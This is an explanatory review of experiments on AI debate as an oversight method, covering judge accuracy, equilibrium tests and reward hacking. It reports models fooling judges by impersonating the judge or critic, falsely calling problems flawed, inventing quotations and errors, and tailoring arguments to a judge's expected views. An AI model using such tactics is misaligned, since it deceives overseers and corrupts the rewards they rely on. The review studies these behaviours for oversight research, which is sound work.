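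In a *fresh-opponent test*, we freeze one debater, train a new opponent against it, and measure how much better the new opponent does than the old one. Suppose Alice wins 60% of debates against the Bob she trained with. If a new Bob cuts her win rate to 35%, the original pair was far from equilibrium. If he cuts it only to 58%, and a new Alice gains just as little against the old Bob, the pair is close to equilibrium, at least among strategies that training can find.

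In a *late-training test*, we check whether the judge can still tell right answers from wrong ones after the debaters have trained for a long time. We need this test as well because two debaters who both mislead the judge can be at an equilibrium, where a fresh opponent would gain little.

Researchers can tell whether the honest side won or the judge was right only if they know the correct answers, so most experiments use reading comprehension questions, mathematics or code.

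### From selected debaters to trained ones

Many early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. In the version Julian Michael describes in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters can read and quote from a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words, but the judge can't read it. The usual baseline is *consultancy*, in which one debater argues without an opponent for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time.

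In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly help human judges. Michael and colleagues (2023) had more success with skilled human debaters and texts hidden from the judges. Their judges were more accurate under debate than under consultancy. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the errors under consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Debates between copies of GPT-4 did not bring the same benefit.

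Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) made language models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the best. Judges reached more accurate verdicts when these more persuasive models debated. But Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) found smaller gains over consultancy on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge sees the same problem as the debaters. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that the advantage on QuALITY also shrinks when the judge can read the text. Some of the earlier gains may therefore have come from showing the judge missing evidence rather than helping the judge check an argument.

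Training debaters changes the model itself, unlike selecting good arguments. Ansh Radhakrishnan reported in 2023 that attempts at Anthropic to train debaters had not significantly improved the judge's accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael were the first to report an improvement, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). They trained a model on QuALITY with a variant of direct preference optimisation, a method that teaches a model to prefer the better of two outputs, and measured its skill by how often it beat other versions of itself. The judge became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled, but training consultants to be more persuasive had no such effect.

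This is a good result on the skill test. But each debater had to defend an assigned answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether debaters who can choose their answer will learn to choose the right one.

### Training against a weaker judge

The most direct evidence on that question comes from Google DeepMind. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) describes training a model on debates about competition mathematics. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model's verdicts provide the reward. Reward hacking means earning more reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

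Each debate has three steps:

1. Alice reads a problem and writes a solution that ends in an answer.
2. Bob reads the problem and her solution, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads everything and decides whether Alice's final answer is right. It does this eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

Alice and Bob are the same model with different prompts, so training updates both at once. Each can reason privately before writing. They use a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which doesn't change during training. The judge solves about 67% of the test problems by itself. The debaters' model starts slightly below this level but soon passes it.

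Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two other ways of training Alice. In one, the same judge read her solution without a critique. In the other, a program compared her answer with the known one, which gives an approximate upper limit on the accuracy that training on a judge's verdicts could achieve. The table shows the highest accuracy each method reached on problems outside the training set.

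| What determined Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge, without a critique | 72.6% |
| The judge, after a debate | 74.7% |
| The known answer | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The gain is only about two percentage points, and the reported 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak overstates its certainty because, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They ran the judge-only method three times, debate four times with slightly different settings, and training on known answers once.

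The results after the peak matter more. When the judge worked alone, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, but with debate her accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer can identify the most accurate version of the model and keep it only if the task has known answers. Otherwise the developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that stays accurate is much safer.

The researchers also measured how well the judge distinguished right answers from wrong ones, using the Matthews correlation coefficient:

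(*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

Here *TP* and *FN* are the numbers of right answers the judge accepts and rejects, and *FP* and *TN* are the numbers of wrong answers it accepts and rejects. Perfect judgement scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 72 of them but also accepts 20 of the 25 wrong ones. The judge is correct 77% of the time, but its coefficient is only about 0.26 because it accepts most of the wrong answers.

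The coefficient fell steadily without Bob, as Alice learned to fool the judge, but remained stable for much longer with him. This is the best available result on the late-training test, although it covers only one kind of task and training runs of this length.

The transcripts show that when Alice trained without an opponent, she fooled the judge by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge or from Bob, who took no part in these runs but was mentioned in her instructions. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. She also used authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and often just repeated her steps. When Alice trained with Bob, she did not learn to impersonate others, though she still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally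 called a problem flawed.

### What the checkpoints show about equilibrium

Two debaters may keep adapting to each other even when their reward is stable. Kenton and colleagues therefore saved copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and had Alice from each checkpoint debate Bob from the same point, from 5% of the training run earlier, and from 5% later.

Later versions of Alice did better than earlier ones against the same Bob during roughly the first 40% of training. Later versions of Bob also did better against the same Alice, but only during about the first 25%. After those points, neither improved consistently. The researchers saw no clear cycles, and Alice's accuracy levelled off at about the same time as its performance against Bob.

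These results are consistent with an equilibrium, and they are evidence against a rapid cycle in which each debater keeps exploiting the other's latest weakness. But they don't rule out a slow cycle, in which two checkpoints 5% apart would use almost the same strategy and have nearly the same win rates. A new Bob trained only against the final Alice might also find an attack that none of the saved versions used.

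Training can also level off before the debaters reach an equilibrium. To see whether Bob could have done better, Kenton and colleagues trained him on solutions from a fixed version of Alice, with rewards based on the known answers. When they rewarded him for saying whether each solution was right, he learned to do so reasonably well. When they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy or too hard to change.

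This experiment shows that Bob's model can recognise more errors than he can get the judge to accept. It doesn't measure how much he could gain in the ordinary game, because that game rewards him for defeating Alice even when she is right. The experiment also used a different Alice from the one trained through debate.

### Why Bob needed a word limit

The researchers tested limits of 50, 100 and 150 words on Bob's critiques and deducted reward when he exceeded them. In earlier trials without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long critiques. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that Alice's accuracy collapsed in these trials.

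The favourable results therefore apply to a restricted game, in which Bob can write at most 150 words. A Bob who could write more would have a much better strategy, so the pair would fail a fresh-opponent test without the limit. The limit may also prevent an honest Bob from fully explaining a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think critics will usually learn to fool the judge unless the rules restrict them.

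Even with the limit, Bob did not become honest. He often conceded early in training but rarely later. Some of his critiques identified steps that Alice had skipped, while others complained about trivial ambiguities, such as whether the numbers in a problem were real or complex. The researchers instructed him in one prompt to confirm correct solutions and in another to make the strongest case against Alice. Training produced the same behaviour with both prompts, because he received more reward for attacking.

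Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that it is acceptable for Bob to lie as long as Alice learns to give correct answers, because developers would keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty.

Suppose Bob's exaggerations lower the judge's acceptance rate from 90% to 30% for right answers and from 40% to 10% for wrong ones. The judge is still three times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, so Alice still has a reason to be right. She would have none if Bob could make the judge reject everything. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems in which the first debater's accuracy rose even though the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

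This aim is weaker than that of the 2018 proposal, where both debaters try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium. The experiment is evidence that debate can improve Alice's answers, but it is also evidence against the idea that competition alone makes both debaters honest.

Developers could also train a model to check whether a critic's objections are valid. DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), a model that writes mathematical proofs, used a version of this idea by training on critiques of critiques.

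### Weaker judges and deliberately misleading debaters

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems by itself. Without a critique, Alice soon learned to fool the judge. Adding Bob's critique slowed the decline in the judge's judgement, and letting Alice reply slowed it further. With the reply, Alice's accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate training with the stronger judge.

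The reply had no such benefit when the judge was at full strength. The debates also didn't look much like the honest exchanges the theory describes. Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Alice used bold text, capitals and accusations in her reply. The judge still focused more on the mathematics after her reply, which may explain the improvement.

In another experiment, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. She did so early in training, sometimes openly, as when she wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". But right answers received more reward, and she eventually reached about the same peak accuracy as an Alice with normal instructions. When the researchers also told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, he kept inventing errors throughout training and the judge performed worse, but Alice still improved.

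This shows that the reward can override an instruction. The researchers call it a mild test. They leave for future work the study of models that have learned to misbehave, which might resort to exploration hacking.

### Does training Bob make a difference?

If an ordinary model with a good prompt can criticise Alice well enough, developers might not need to train Bob at all. The research group Arcadia Alignment investigated this in 2026 by selecting from many sampled arguments as a cheaper substitute for training:

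1. For each question, Alice's model generates 50 solutions, and Bob's model generates 50 critiques of each one.
2. A judge estimates the probability that the solution is right after reading each critique.
3. To imitate a stronger Bob, the researchers give more weight to critiques that lower this probability.
4. To imitate a stronger Alice, they give more weight to solutions that do well against Bob.

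The weights are those a debater would produce by drawing *n* arguments from the pool and using the best. If the pool contains *N* arguments and we rank them from worst to best, the argument at rank *r* gets the weight

(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

With 50 arguments and one draw, each argument has a 2% chance of being used, but increasing the number of draws to ten raises the best argument's chance to 18%. Arcadia Alignment could therefore vary each debater's strength separately without generating new arguments.

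The main experiment used 28 questions from three sets: coding problems, mathematical proofs in Lean, and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the debaters, and Qwen3.6-35B was the main judge. On the coding problems, selecting solutions for the judge's approval alone raised Alice's win rate but lowered her accuracy, as in the DeepMind baseline. Adding critiques prevented this. But strengthening Bob made no clear difference to solution accuracy in any of the three sets.

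The result is inconclusive because there were too few questions to detect a small benefit from a stronger Bob, and the method can find only arguments that the original models already produce fairly often. Generating the arguments cost about $500 per question when the debate included a reply from Alice, which limits how far the researchers can extend the method.

In preliminary trials with real training, however, Kenton and colleagues found that debate with a frozen critic did no better than training with the judge alone. They concluded that the critic, Bob, has to learn along with Alice.

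The difference may come from what Alice can learn across many problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, Alice's ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than her mathematical skill did. A trick that fools one judge or critic may work on nearly every problem, whereas solving each problem takes different mathematics. Training on thousands of problems could therefore teach Alice to defeat a fixed Bob. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that selecting the best arguments separately for each question wouldn't reveal this.

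### When a critique helps the judge

Debate training works only if Bob's critiques lead the judge to better verdicts. Elasky and colleagues studied when this happens, without training any models. Alice proposed a solution, and Bob could agree or disagree. The researchers compared this with *open consultancy*, in which Alice defends the same solution alone. Unlike ordinary consultancy, open consultancy doesn't force her to defend an answer she would not have given.

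The experiments used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. They scored the judge's verdicts by macro-F1, which is the average of one F1 score for right answers and another for wrong answers. The first is high only if the judge accepts most right answers and few wrong ones, and the second only if it rejects most wrong answers and few right ones. A judge therefore can't score well by accepting everything.

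| Debaters and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
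| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

The last two changes are not statistically significant. The first depends partly on the judge's instructions, because a simpler prompt improved the consultancy verdicts and reduced the gain to 7.3 points.

Where debate helped, it mainly reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers, by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected right answers about as often as before. Accepting fewer wrong answers is useful for training because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat the mistake.

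Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for a benefit. Bob must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check what he says. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. For example, under consultancy, gpt-oss-20B checked the solution in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, but when it also had a critique, it did so in only 16% to 31%. It often summarised Bob's objection without checking whether it was true.

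Because the two conditions always held or failed together, the study can't show how much each one matters. The researchers call their explanation a hypothesis because they have only five pairings. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge?*, updated in June 2026 with a set of mathematics problems, says that debate helps when the judge is above a certain level of capability. That capability can't simply be the ability to solve the problems, because Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight alone but benefited a great deal from debate.

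Arguments after Bob's opening made almost no difference. In the three successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. Alice's reply did help the weakened judge in the DeepMind result, but that benefit appeared during training, when Bob had learned to mislead the judge. Elasky and colleagues tested only untrained debaters and say that later arguments could still be useful in training.

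Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how well oversight works as the overseen system becomes stronger than its overseer. They used four games: debate, the deception game Mafia, a game about finding hidden backdoors in code, and one called Wargames. They measured each side's ability with Elo ratings, which rise with wins and fall with losses, as in chess. They also measured the success rate of *nested oversight*, in which each system oversees a stronger one, which then oversees one stronger still. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest such rate of the four games for a given difference in ratings. But in every game, the success rate fell as the overseen system became stronger. A judge that works well with today's debaters may therefore fail the late-training test once the debaters improve enough.

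Nearly all these judges are AI systems, and people may respond differently. In an experiment where each person judged only one debate, so that earlier debates could not influence the verdict, debate helped people correct their judgements but did not do the same for weaker AI judges (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). Results with AI judges may therefore underestimate what debate could do for people. But Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI judges to do most of the judging in training, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

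### Arguing against one's own beliefs

In most of these experiments, a "dishonest" debater is one with the wrong answer, but a debater that believes its answer isn't lying. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (October 2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether models argue better for positions they hold.

The researchers collected 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, and asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times. They treated a model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded those on which any model changed its answer, which left 145. The models debated one another on these questions, with three turns each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the winners.

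The models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But when Carro and colleagues had GPT-5 compare each model's arguments for the two sides, it rated the arguments against the model's beliefs more highly, especially for clarity and relevance.

Before some debates, the researchers told a model that the judge was someone likely to disagree with it. The model then tended to choose the position it expected the judge to prefer, even though this meant arguing against its own belief. The actual judge did not play this character and had instructions to be objective.

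The result gives some support to the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge is also a language model and may share many of the debaters' beliefs, so a debater could win more often with its own view because the judge already agreed with it. The questions also have no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show that the winning side was right. Since nobody trained the models to debate, it also doesn't show whether the advantage would last as they became more skilled.

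When the debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage. Bob has the same advantage in the DeepMind experiment, because he chooses his critique after reading Alice's solution, while she must write one that withstands any critique. Carro and colleagues also ran debates in which both sides wrote at the same time. This removes the advantage, but neither side can answer the other's latest point.

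### A first attempt to train prover-estimator debate

The trained debates discussed so far don't split claims recursively, so they don't test the protocols in the theorems. Guan and Hou tried to train prover-estimator debate, in which Alice splits a claim into subclaims and Bob gives each one a probability. They used questions from QuALITY and started both debaters from the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Larger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged the final subclaims.

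They updated Bob five times for each update of Alice, in line with the schedule recommended for this protocol. They trained him with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between his probability and the outcome. If he gives a subclaim an 80% chance, he scores 0.04 if it is true and 0.64 if it is false. A debater who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In the theorems' protocol, Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's, and people judge only the last subclaim. Here, Bob instead learned from the larger models' labels for individual subclaims. That should have made his task easier, but his scores kept fluctuating and his accuracy stayed around 60%.

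Training barely changed Alice's strategy from the original model's, and her average reward was usually negative. In a sample debate with a three-billion-parameter version, her subclaims drifted from the claim they should have supported, and Bob gave probabilities near 50% at every level. An eight-billion-parameter version took four days to train for 120 rounds and did no better.

Guan and Hou conclude that the rewards in the theory don't necessarily give debaters something they can learn from. They call the failures structural and not just a matter of scale. But they say that small models, shallow debates and unreliable judgements of the final subclaims probably contributed, and their experiment can't separate these causes.

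We can't infer much about equilibrium from the experiment either, because a new opponent might gain a great deal against a debater that has hardly changed since the start of training. The experiment also doesn't show whether the protocol prevents obfuscated arguments, because Alice never learned to make coherent arguments and the researchers did not measure obfuscation.

Guan and Hou suggest making the final judgements reliable first, then collecting sensible subclaims and training Bob on them alone. After that, developers could train the two debaters together. Guan and Hou would test for obfuscation only once this works, using deep arguments with hidden flaws and subclaims that differ greatly in how hard they are to check.
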